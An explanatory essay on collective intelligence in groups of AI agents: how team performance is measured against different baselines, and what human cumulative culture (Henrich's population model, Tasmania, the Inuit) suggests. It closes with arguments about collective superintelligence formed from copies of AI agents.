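# Culture, self-play and collective intelligence as routes to more capable AI agents

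## What would it mean for a group of AI agents to be more capable than its members?

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems better than its members could alone. Psychologists, economists and biologists have long studied it in juries, markets and ant colonies. More recently, AI researchers have begun to look for it in groups of AI systems. They train systems against one another, have several work on one task, or let large populations exchange messages, and then measure whether the group can do anything a single system cannot.

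Human societies can do things that none of their members could do alone, though it is hard to say where this ability lies. Leonard Read argued in *I, Pencil* (1958) that nobody on earth knows how to make a pencil. The cedar came from northern California and the graphite from Ceylon, the metal band needed zinc and copper miners, and the eraser needed rape-seed oil and sulfur chloride. The president of the pencil company knew only a small part of this, and no one directed the whole process. Read used the example to argue against central planning, but his observation about know-how holds without that conclusion. A vaccine depends on at least as many trades. The ability to make pencils and vaccines must lie partly in the skills of specialists, partly in the arrangements that join their work, and partly in machines, manuals and methods that outlast the people who devised them. AI agents might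 gain from one another through each of these three sources, and the evidence differs for each.

### Models, agents and multi-agent systems

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to do tasks such as answering questions, translating and writing code. It produces text one token (often a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the tokens before it. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, usually billions of numbers that set how strongly the units of its network affect one another. Training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes pre-training, in which a model takes in billions or trillions of examples, from post-training, which refines the model for particular uses.

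Reinforcement learning is a kind of post-training. The model attempts a task, some procedure scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make behavior that scored well more likely. In mathematics or programming, a computer can score the attempt by checking the answer or running tests. The score can also depend on another agent, as in a game.

Ordinary use of a model does not change its weights. Two copies of a model therefore start with the same knowledge and much the same blind spots, and one copy learns what the other has discovered only if someone passes it on or retrains the model. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and they can often solve harder problems when allowed to write more of it. Researchers therefore often use the number of tokens as a rough measure of how much computation a system puts into a task.

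An agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps. Developers usually build one by adding software, called scaffolding, to a language model. The scaffolding gives the model tools such as a web browser or a memory and feeds the results back to the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "delegating tasks to other agents" as something an agent may do, which makes the distinction between one agent and a group less clear.

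*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-agent from multi-agent systems by counting decision loops. A system has one agent if one running model does all the perceiving, planning and acting in a single sequence, no matter how many tools it calls or how often it criticises its own drafts. A multi-agent system has two or more agents, which may run on copies of one model or on different models. The paper describes such a system by its agents, the environment they share, who can send messages to whom, and the rules for combining their work. Agents may work in isolation until a last step joins their outputs, they may all talk to one another, or a central agent (an orchestrator) may hand out subtasks and collect the results. Some systems combine these patterns.

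### Three routes that are easy to confuse

Interaction during training can make each agent better. When two copies of a program play a game against each other, every improvement in one gives the other a harder opponent. The gain is stored in the agent's weights, so the agent keeps the skill when a developer runs it alone. To test this route, researchers compare an agent trained with others to one trained alone.

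Several agents can work as a team at run time by dividing a task, checking one another's work or arguing about the answer. This doesn't change their weights, and any advantage lasts only as long as they work together. The comparison in this case is between the team and its members.

Agents can store knowledge as notes, code or tested methods, so that later agents don't have to start from nothing. People do this on an enormous scale, in what is called cumulative culture. The agents don't need to share any training or run at the same time. The group is more capable than its members in this sense if later agents can do things that the first agents could not, and that no agent could have worked out alone with the same effort.

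Success on one route is weak evidence about the others. For example, if a program becomes excellent at chess by playing itself, that is no reason to think a committee of five copies would play better than one.

The routes can also reinforce each other, however. *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving* (2026) describes a cycle in which several language models collaborate, each model then trains on the group's outputs (a technique called distillation), and the improved models collaborate again. Collaboration after the cycle beat the original collaboration by 14.9% on average. Because the members of such a loop improve along with the group, a better group result does not by itself mean that the group's lead over its members has grown.

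### Weak and strong synergy

In group psychology, Meslec and Curseu's *Too close or too far hurts* uses "weak synergy" for a group that performs better than its average member and "strong synergy" for a group that performs better than its best member. A group whose members differ in skill can achieve weak synergy without collaborating, by letting the most skilled member answer every question. "Collective intelligence" ought therefore to mean strong synergy when the question is whether groups of agents have abilities that single agents lack.

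Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, a study of the agents on the social network Moltbook, write the condition as an inequality:

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is what agent i produces alone from input x, and g is what the group produces from the same agents under the interaction structure I. Group and individual results must be measured on the same scale, such as the share of questions answered correctly. The structure I covers who reads whose work, in what order, and how the group settles on a result. The formula includes it because the same agents may satisfy the inequality under one structure and fail it under another. Li and colleagues point out that agents that never read each other's outputs amount to n independent agents, however capable each may be. A vote over their separate answers can still do better than the best voter, but the vote is then part of the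 structure. Li and colleagues also require that nobody set a hierarchy or protocol in advance, which suits an open platform, but the inequality applies just as well to a team with assigned roles.

Definitions vary. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, count a team as strongly synergistic if it "matches or exceeds" its best member. By this definition, a team that always defers to its expert would qualify, although it can do nothing that the expert cannot.

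### How the baseline decides the verdict

Whether a team counts as better depends on what it is compared with. Suppose agents A, B and C each answer the same 100 questions alone. A gets 70 right, B 60 and C 50. B or C correctly answers 18 of the 30 questions that A misses. The three then discuss every question and submit a joint answer, which is right 73 times. Finally, A tries again alone, using as many tokens as the whole discussion did, and gets 76 right.

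| Baseline | Baseline score | The team's 73 is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average member | 60 | 13 above |
| Best member | 70 | 3 above |
| Single agent with the team's computation | 76 | 3 below |
| Perfect router | 88 | 15 below |

One could truthfully write that teamwork raised accuracy by 13 points here, and also that it lowered accuracy by 3.

Comparing a team with its average member makes sense for someone who doesn't know which agent is best and would otherwise pick one at random. But adding a weak agent can make the team look better by this measure. If a fourth agent joins and gets only 20 questions right, the average drops to 50, and the team's margin over it grows by 10 points even if the team's answers stay the same.

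Strong synergy is measured against the best member, which is a practical baseline because a developer who has tested the agents can simply use A. But this comparison ignores how much computation the group uses. A team of three may use three times the computation of one agent, or far more if its members read and answer each other at length, and extra computation often helps a single agent too. This problem hardly arises with people, because nobody can give one pencil-maker the working hours of a thousand, but giving a language model more computation takes little more than a change of settings.

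*Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the team with a compute-matched single agent. It proposes a "collaboration gain", Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S, where Φ_M is the team's performance and Φ_S is the best that one agent can achieve with the same total resources. Only values above 1 count as a gain from collaboration. The single agent may use any strategy that doesn't involve collaboration, such as answering many times and keeping the most common answer. In the invented case, Γ is 73/76, or 0.96, whereas comparing the team with A without matching compute gives 73/70, or 1.04.

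"The same resources" can mean several things. Kim and colleagues equalised the maximum number of steps, so each member of a team got fewer steps than the lone agent. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) equalised the tokens used for intermediate reasoning, leaving out prompts and final answers. That count would understate the resources used by a team whose members keep rereading a long discussion. Elapsed time is a separate matter, because agents that work in parallel may finish sooner than one agent with the same total budget. For some users, that is reason enough to run a team.

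Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason why this baseline is hard to beat. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that team members write after reading C. Since M comes from C alone, a theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

The messages that agents in a team send each other cannot carry more information about the answer than the material they were written from. An ideal single agent with that material could write the same messages itself and answer from them, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than that of a team that answers from the messages. In experiments on questions that require several linked facts, a single agent matched or beat the teams at every budget except the smallest.

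The theorem is sound, but its premises are narrow. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that real models use long or cluttered material badly, so a team that filters the material may do better. M also stops depending on C alone once a team member looks something up or runs on a different model with knowledge of its own. Finally, the theorem covers information but not the work of finding an answer. The axioms of geometry determine its theorems, but proving them still takes work, which a team might organise better.

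The last baseline, the perfect router, involves no discussion either. A router is a program that sends each question to one model out of several, and a perfect one would always choose a model that answers correctly, if there is any. Write Y(q, i) = 1 if agent i answers question q correctly and 0 otherwise. Over N questions, the best member and the perfect router differ only in the order of two operations:

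best member = maxᵢ [ (1/N) Σ_q Y(q, i) ]

perfect router = (1/N) Σ_q [ maxᵢ Y(q, i) ]

The router's score is always at least as high as the best agent's, and it is higher whenever another agent gets something right that the best one misses. A team can beat the router only by solving questions that every member got wrong alone, which would be about the clearest sign of a new ability that test scores can give. A team that scores below the router may also have solved such questions. In the invented case, 12 questions defeated all three agents. Through discussion, the team could have solved 5 of those but settled on wrong answers to 20 others that at least one agent had right, and the total would still be 73. The total doesn't show these gains and losses, so it helps to look at the individual questions.

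No one can build a perfect router, because that would require knowing in advance which answers are right. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and the best fell between 10.6 and 29.4 percentage points short of a perfect router's score. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) quotes figures showing a similar gap on another benchmark, where the best single model scored 68.0, the best working router 71.9 and a perfect router 91.6.

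Luck can also inflate a perfect router's score. If ten agents guess at random on four-option questions, a perfect router would score 94%, because all ten are wrong only 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, of the time. Lu and colleagues checked for this on their own benchmark by drawing ten answers from each model and taking the majority answer. The perfect router's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so on that benchmark, at least, the gap came mostly from real differences between the models.

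The choice of baseline changes the conclusion in published work too. Pappu and colleagues had teams of four language models discuss 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The members averaged 67.3% alone and the best of them scored 78%, while a perfect router would have reached 88.8%. The team scored 76% without help, and 83% when the experimenters told it which member had the most expertise on each question. Pappu and colleagues report that the teams failed to achieve strong synergy, which they define as outperforming the best member. On this test, however, they measured the shortfall against the router, which is a much stricter standard. With the expert named, the team met their definition, but only by five questions in a hundred, and the experimenters identified the expert from the answer key, which no working team would have.

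## How did culture and cooperation make humans powerful?

Human societies achieve strong synergy on a far larger scale than any committee. Their members together can do far more than one person could work out in a lifetime, starting from nothing. Most people alone would not work out how to make a good winter coat. Many anthropologists and psychologists explain this gap by cumulative culture, the knowledge and skill that people pass on and improve until no individual could have invented them alone.

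*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) illustrates this with the Central Inuit, who hunted seals and caribou in the Canadian Arctic. They made their winter clothing from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur has the right thickness, and stitched it with needles that left holes narrower than the thread. They had no good wood for bows, so they built short, recurved ones from driftwood, horn and antler, and lashed a web of sinew to the back to take the tension that would otherwise snap the bow. Bow makers elsewhere glued the sinew on, but the Inuit probably had no glue that would work in the damp cold. It is unlikely that one person discovered all of these techniques.

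As with the pencil, no one person has to hold all of a society's knowledge. People who know different parts of it may combine them, and *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes this as a source of innovations that can drive cumulative culture.

### How improvements accumulate

Culture accumulates only if each improvement survives until somebody adds the next one. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares this to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns forward but cannot slip back. In his account, apes are inventive enough but copy one another too loosely for an invention to last, whereas children copy closely and adults teach them.

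When an adult opens a puzzle box using some plainly useless steps, children copy those steps too, whereas chimpanzees mostly skip them and get the reward faster. Boyd and colleagues think this habit helps children outside the laboratory, because many useful practices contain steps whose purpose nobody can see. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long leaching and toasting make it edible. A cook who skipped some of these steps would taste nothing wrong, and small doses of cyanide would cause harm only much later.

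Faithful copying preserves what a group has but doesn't improve it. Improvement comes from experiments, accidents and mistakes, as long as people copy the good results more often than the bad ones. In 1824 a Greenlandic hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to shoot from his kayak, which veered off course whenever he put down the paddle to aim. He fastened a wooden plate to the stern to imitate a ship's rudder, but it worked badly. Younger hunters copied him anyway, perhaps because he was successful and respected. They were embarrassed by their crude rudders and hid them below the waterline, where the plates turned out to hold the kayak steady. Over fifty years, small changes turned these plates into the modern keel.

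Reimer's imitators chose a good hunter to copy, and they benefited without needing to understand hydrodynamics. Boyd and colleagues argue that this kind of selective copying can produce new designs with almost no insight. If someone copies the bow of the best bowyer in the village and the sinew plaiting of the best hunter in the next one, the resulting bow may be better than either person's. Copying whatever is most common would not have this effect, because a rare improvement would never spread.

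The same habits can spread useless or harmful practices. People who copy everything about a successful person pick up irrelevant traits too, and a false belief can persist for generations if nobody's experience plainly contradicts it.

### How much is due to individual reasoning?

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual intelligence a larger role. He says humans occupy a "cognitive niche", meaning that they reason about cause and effect and so can devise, within a lifetime, traps, tools and poisons suited to wherever they live. He also thinks social learning matters, because language and imitation let many people benefit from the work one person puts into a discovery.

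Boyd and colleagues reply that saving effort by copying would not, on its own, have helped the population. Suppose that the right behavior for the current environment brings a benefit b, but working it out takes effort that reduces the gain to b − c. The first imitators copy people who worked it out and get nearly b, so natural selection favors imitation. As imitators become common, they increasingly copy other imitators, so their information is further removed from anyone who examined the environment, which may have changed since. Imitation spreads until the losses from outdated information cancel the benefit of saving effort. Imitators then also get b − c, so the average person is no better off than before anyone imitated.

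Culture therefore has to do more than save effort. In the models that Boyd and colleagues favor, people learn for themselves when the evidence is clear and copy when it isn't, or they start from the previous generation's best design and make small changes, which succeed more often than large ones. They also choose whom to copy. Each of these strategies improves what the next learner can learn from. The argument refutes a simple version of Pinker's position, but a defender could accept all of it and still hold that reasoning produced most of the improvements.

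Two Arctic expeditions offer some evidence on how far people can get by reasoning without inherited knowledge. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two well-supplied ships to look for the Northwest Passage, and the ice trapped them at King William Island. In *Culture*, an essay for the Leakey Foundation, Boyd reports that 129 men died, mainly from starvation and scurvy, in a region where the Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years. Roald Amundsen wintered on the same island in 1903 and 1904, learned from the local Netsilik how to make skin clothing and hunt seals, and kept his crew alive. The comparison is imperfect because Amundsen had only six companions, whereas Franklin's much larger crew was trying to live off land that supported only small groups of Inuit, and lead from their food tins may have weakened them.

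The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test, because they already knew how to live in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older members, and custom required burying the dead with their possessions. The survivors had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears. They remembered that these tools existed, and char were plentiful in the streams, but for about 40 years they could not work out how to make the tools again. Around 1862 a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with all three tools, which the Polar Inuit adopted at once.

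In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues gave the same battery of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tasks about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68%. On social tasks, such as following a gaze or learning a solution by watching, the children averaged 74% and the apes 33 to 36%. So children seem to surpass apes in the social skills that culture depends on before they surpass them in reasoning about objects. One objection is that the experimenters were human, so only the children interacted with a member of their own species. Boyd and colleagues grant that adult humans surpass apes in causal reasoning, but this study doesn't show by how much.

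In 2019, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested whether a technology can improve without its users understanding it any better. Participants tried to make a wheel roll faster down a track by sliding four weights along its spokes. Each had five attempts and passed the last two designs, with their speeds, to the next person in a chain of five. The wheels got faster along the chains, but participants late in the chain were no better than those at the start at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. Trial and error would work less well for a kayak, which has many more possible designs than a wheel with four weights. Still, the result shows that improvement does not require understanding, contrary to the strongest form of the cognitive account.

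### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, extend the argument from survival skills to invention in general. They compare a society to a brain with people as its neurons, and they argue that an innovation doesn't depend on a particular genius any more than a thought depends on a particular neuron. For example, at least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently, had both read Thomas Malthus and travelled among islands. Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that these are selected examples and that nobody has examined a random sample of inventions.

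Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that the rate of innovation depends on how many people can learn from one another, how accurately they learn, and how much they vary in what they try. Cooperation affects the first two. A skilled hunter has no obvious reason to train a rival, but Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed in 2001 that learners defer to experts, flattering and helping them in exchange for being allowed close enough to watch. Norms can also help knowledge spread. Marriage rules, for example, create in-laws with obligations to each other, which connects families that would otherwise have little contact. But norms can also obstruct the flow of knowledge, as the burial custom of the Polar Inuit did, and Muthukrishna and Henrich suspect that strong patent laws do so today.

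There is evidence that larger cities produce more patents per person. This fits the theory that contact among residents makes them more inventive, but inventive people also move to large cities, so we can't conclude from the correlation alone that contact is the cause.

### Henrich's model of population size and skill

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, put the link between numbers and skill into a formula. Take a population of N people who can learn from one another, each with some level z of a skill such as making nets. In every generation all learners try to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than their teacher, and a few do better through luck or experiment. The average skill z̄ then changes in each generation by

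Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

α is how far the most typical copy falls short of the teacher's skill, so it is large for skills that are hard to learn. β measures how widely the learners' results vary. ln N is the natural logarithm of N, and 0.577 is Euler's constant.

The formula follows in a few steps from an assumption about the shape of the scatter. Henrich uses the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards high values. If its peak is at a and its spread is β, the mean lies a little to the right of the peak:

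z̄ = a + 0.577β

The chance that one person's skill is below some level x is exp(−e^(−(x − a)/β)). The chance that all N people are below x is that number raised to the power N, which gives the same curve again, moved to the right by β ln N. The best of N people therefore has an expected skill of

z_best = a + β(0.577 + ln N)

which is β ln N above the average. Choosing the best teacher gains this much. Learners' results then scatter around a peak α below the teacher, with the same spread β, so on average copying changes the skill by −α + 0.577β. Adding the gain from choosing to the change from copying gives Henrich's formula.

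Skill improves if Δz̄ is above zero, which requires a population larger than

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

For α = 7 and β = 1, the exponent is 6.423 and the critical size is about 616. For a slightly harder skill with α = 8, the critical size is about 1,674.

| People who can learn from one another | Change per generation, α = 7 | Change per generation, α = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | +1.87 | +0.87 |
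| 1,000 | +0.48 | −0.52 |
| 100 | −1.82 | −2.82 |

If such a population shrinks from 4,000 to 1,000, the easier skill improves more slowly and the harder one begins to decay, even though nobody has become less intelligent.

*Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (Henrich, 2006) gives the example of an archery master who scores 150 and trains 1,000 novices, most of whom end up scoring between 20 and 40. With the corresponding values of α = 120 and β = 20, the formula implies that the best novice should score about 180 and become a better master than the last one. If the class had only 10 novices, the best should score about 88, and the school's skill would decline from there.

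Because N enters the model as a logarithm, each doubling of the population adds the same 0.69β, whether it is from 100 people to 200 or from one million to two million. Better teaching has a larger effect, since reducing α by β cuts the critical population by a factor of 2.7. Because only the best result gets copied, a population that makes varied mistakes also improves faster than one in which everybody makes the same mistake.

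### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians lost some of their technology. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. The Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers 7,000 years old, and fifteen for every bone tool in layers 4,000 years old. Bone tools then disappeared. Fish bones disappeared from sites all over the island by about 3,800 years ago. Stone tools, which are easier to copy, got somewhat better over the same period.

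Henrich estimates that of the 4,000 inhabitants, perhaps 800 to 1,000 could have learned any given skill from one another. In his account, the flooding of the land bridge left too few people to maintain the harder skills, but enough to maintain the simpler ones.

Dwight Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, argues that the Tasmanians suffered no harmful loss. He says their tools were sufficient for their needs, and that skills probably disappeared because people had changed how they got their food. Henrich answered with a comparison among foraging peoples. He counted the parts in each group's most complex tools and found that climate accounted for about half of the variation. Tasmania scored 7, against the 27.4 predicted from its climate. The Tiwi, on islands off northern Australia, were also isolated and scored 6 against a predicted 14.6. The people of Groote Eylandt had the same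 climate as the Tiwi but kept in touch with the mainland, and they scored close to the prediction. This suggests that isolation limited tool complexity, although the evidence comes from only a few islands. The Andaman Islanders scored well above their prediction, and Henrich had only hints from old travellers' reports that they had enough outside contact to explain it.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues criticized both the model and the evidence in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They say bone points are the only artifact that the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and making one takes little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making baskets, canoes and shell necklaces, which are harder to make. It is also uncertain whether the Tasmanians ever fished, since the old fish bones may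 have come from the stomachs of butchered seals, a possibility Henrich had acknowledged.

Their theoretical objection is that people in small societies don't seek out the single most skilled person. Children learn mostly from their parents, and if everyone did only that, or only copied the most common behavior, population size would make no difference to skill. Henrich had dealt with part of this in 2004. If learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the change becomes

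Δz̄ = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

Everything happens more slowly, but the critical population is the same as long as p is above zero. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, the reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), cites field studies in which people first learn from a parent and later update from someone more successful, especially in skills where people differ a lot. Aka foragers, for example, learn from great hunters. The reply seems right on this point, because the critics' result holds only if nobody ever copies the successful.

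The wider statistical evidence is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside a rival explanation such as environmental risk, and only two of them supported an effect. Mark Collard, one of the critics, had himself reported with colleagues that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits across 40 farming and herding groups (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*). But larger societies also have more specialists, who can spend longer practising one craft, and this could explain the correlation instead.

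Henrich and colleagues object that most of the negative studies used census figures, whereas the N in the model is the number of people who share information, which may be far larger than one camp or language group. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* confirms that the relevant number can be higher or lower than the headcount, depending on who learns from whom. It can be much lower when many people learn from one teacher. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute with field data, because a poor fit can always be blamed on measuring the wrong population. Researchers also don't agree on how to measure complexity. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) substituted a definition based on how strongly the parts of a thing depend on one another, and found that population size then mattered much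 less.

Henrich and colleagues say that little in the theory depends on Tasmania. That is probably the right way to treat the case, because the record shows a simple toolkit and long isolation, but not a series of complex skills being lost one after another.

### Experiments on group size and connection

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because the experimenter decides how many people share information. In 2013, Derex, Marie-Pauline Beugin, Bernard Godelle and Michel Raymond tested groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 people in a computer game. Players were shown how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complex fishing net. They then made their own over a series of rounds, looking at one another's results between rounds. Larger groups lost less of what they had been shown and improved on it more often. They were also more likely to keep both skills, while small groups tended to lose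 one.

Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues varied the number of teachers each learner could copy. In one experiment, which began with a generation of experts, skill fell faster and settled at a lower level when learners had fewer teachers. Learners with several teachers copied from the next best as well as the best.

What learners can see also matters. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* describes an experiment in which some players saw the full combination of resources behind a successful item, while others saw only part of it and had to infer the rest. This difference strongly affected how much the groups accumulated, and in Henrich's terms, showing learners the full combination lowers α.

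A group can make more progress when its members can't all see what everyone else is doing. In 2016, Derex and Boyd had groups of six combine ingredients into increasingly powerful virtual compounds. In some groups, all six could watch one another. Others worked as three pairs, which exchanged members twice during the experiment, according to *Collective minds*. These partly connected groups got further. People in the fully connected groups tended to copy the first good solution and abandon other lines of work, while the separate pairs kept several lines going. The most advanced compounds required products from more than one line, so groups that had converged early lacked the necessary parts.

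This result depends on the task, since full connection would presumably have been faster if a single line of work had led to the best result. But many real inventions combine separate lines of work, and foragers live in something like the partly connected arrangement. In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) describe hunter-gatherer societies as small camps of relatives and non-relatives, with people moving often between them. They think this structure came first and the mental abilities for culture evolved within it.

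These experiments support the mechanism better than the archaeology does. But they last hours rather than generations, and a group of 16 students is much smaller than a population of 1,000, so they can't establish the critical population sizes for real technologies.

### Do other animals have cumulative culture?

Researchers long treated cumulative culture as what separates humans from other animals. Boyd and colleagues wrote in 2011 that there were no convincing examples of animals gradually building up behavior that individuals could not learn alone. Several studies in 2024 weakened that claim.

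Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and colleagues trained bumblebees to open a two-step puzzle box. A bee had to push one tab aside and then another to reach sugar. The first step brought no reward, and bees given up to 24 days with the box never solved it. The experimenters taught a few demonstrators by temporarily rewarding the first step. Some untrained bees then learned both steps from the demonstrators, without ever being rewarded for the first. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to pull out a drawer, hold it open, put a ball in and close it. None managed this in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned it.

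In both experiments, animals learned by observation what they had failed to invent. But humans supplied the invention, so neither experiment shows that animals accumulate improvements on their own. Evidence from wild chimpanzees comes closer to showing this. Cassandra Gunasekaram, Andrea Migliano and colleagues compared genetic traces of past migration with the behavior of chimpanzees at 35 sites in Africa. Populations that had exchanged migrants were more likely to share their most complex foraging techniques, which use several tools in sequence, but not more likely to share simple ones. We would expect this if chimpanzees can reinvent simple techniques but have to learn complex ones from others, although a correlation across sites cannot show how any technique began.

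In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman conclude that human culture is distinctive because it keeps opening up new kinds of things to improve. Accumulation also occurs in other animals. Whale songs build up changes over time, and leafcutter ants have passed on and refined their fungus gardens for millions of years, but in each case the process seems to reach a limit. Morgan and Feldman suggest that human culture is open-ended because we can hold a long sequence of steps in mind, with goals nested inside other goals, and pass it on. A chimpanzee technique of several steps may be near the limit of what a chimpanzee can represent, so even perfect copying would not take it further.

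Open-endedness is hard to demonstrate, since any record is finite and a culture that has stopped changing may only be pausing. Still, the archaeological record shows a striking contrast between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees in Côte d'Ivoire were cracking nuts with stones 4,300 years ago, and they still do so in much the same way. Our own ancestors also made very similar handaxes for over a million years. But when Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make stone tools from the past 3.3 million years, they found that the sequences lengthened quickly after about 600,000 years ago, having until then been no longer than one might expect without cumulative culture.

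## Does the human case give reason to expect the same of AI?

Some AI researchers treat the human record as a guide to how AI might advance. Their argument has four premises:

1. Human brains changed little while human power grew enormously.
2. The growth came from accumulated knowledge and coordinated work.
3. Accumulation and coordination required social learning, large numbers of people and the pressures of living together.
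4. AI agents can have all three.

The premise about brains is most likely to hold for recent history. People ten thousand years ago had much the same brains as people today, but no writing, cities or vaccines. Brains have changed more in the six or seven million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, and ours are now three to four times as large as theirs. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that the two species' brains are still so similar, and the split so recent, that a major change in how they work is unlikely. He therefore prefers explanations of human success that don't require such a change.

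Someone who accepts all four premises can draw two different conclusions. The first is that social life trains individuals to be smarter, so an agent raised among others should also do better alone. The second is that the intelligence belongs to the society as a whole, and its members may be quite ordinary.

### Social life as a training pressure

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, compare a one-player game with Go. In the one-player game, the player puts black stones on a 19 by 19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player adds a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years. An agent gets only as clever as its environment requires, and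 researchers cannot keep building harder environments by hand, which Leibo and colleagues call the "problem problem".

Other learners can supply an agent with new problems that nobody has to design. When one agent changes its strategy, the best reply changes too, and once the others have learned that reply, the first agent has a new problem. Leibo and colleagues call such a sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. Agents that play hide-and-seek against each other, for example, have to keep countering each other's new strategies. Cooperation creates challenges as well. A village that shares a fishing ground needs a rule against overfishing, then somebody to enforce the rule, then a way to make everyone contribute to enforcement.

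The challenges don't necessarily get harder. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, agents can cycle through the same strategies forever. Leibo and colleagues also point out that animals of all kinds face autocurricula, yet only humans have been to the moon. They attribute this to humans' exceptionally long cultural memory, which keeps them from repeatedly learning and forgetting the same things. So even on this version of the argument, social pressure is not enough without a ratchet.

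Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that other agents can keep supplying a learner with new data. An algorithm trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment could not have predicted its result, which helped give rise to quantum physics. An agent that acts in the world can produce new data, but in a small, unchanging world it soon settles into the same few actions and stops learning. Other agents keep changing the world, and each innovation can create an opportunity for another.

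None of the social mechanisms that Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues consider has yet produced this kind of compounding innovation in AI. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, agents eventually end up cycling among a small set of strategies, each of which beats some and loses to others. Competition for scarce resources pushes agents to try neglected options, but they often miss solutions that require cooperation. Imitation spreads only behavior that some agent already shows. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that a system combining all these mechanisms would be more likely to succeed. This is a reasonable conjecture, but the failure of each mechanism alone is not evidence that the combination will work.

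### The society as the intelligent thing

Leibo and colleagues also credit moon landings and symphonies to communities and civilisations, which they regard as the truly intelligent units. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the AI version of this a "collective superintelligence", which consists of many lesser intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system.

In 2020, Ngo described how such a collective might develop from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about as wide a range of cognitive tasks as a person. Running another copy of an AGI would probably cost far less than training the original. The copies could divide a hard task among themselves, so the group could do things the original could not. Ngo therefore thought that superintelligence would most likely be a group.

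Ngo expected two other processes to add to this. One was cultural learning, in which AGIs would learn from one another and share their discoveries. He saw little reason to think that humans had reached the limit of this ability, and thought AGIs might surpass us in it by more than we surpass chimpanzees. The other was recursive improvement, in which AIs improve the training of their successors. Poor coordination might hold the group back, but AGIs could become better than people at the skills coordination requires, such as using language and understanding other minds. Since every member of Ngo's collective already has human-level ability, his argument is little help in judging whether a group of weaker agents could reach that level.

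Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social unit rather than from better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people interacting with a much larger number of AI agents. An agent with a hard problem might make copies of itself, give each copy part of the problem, and combine the results.

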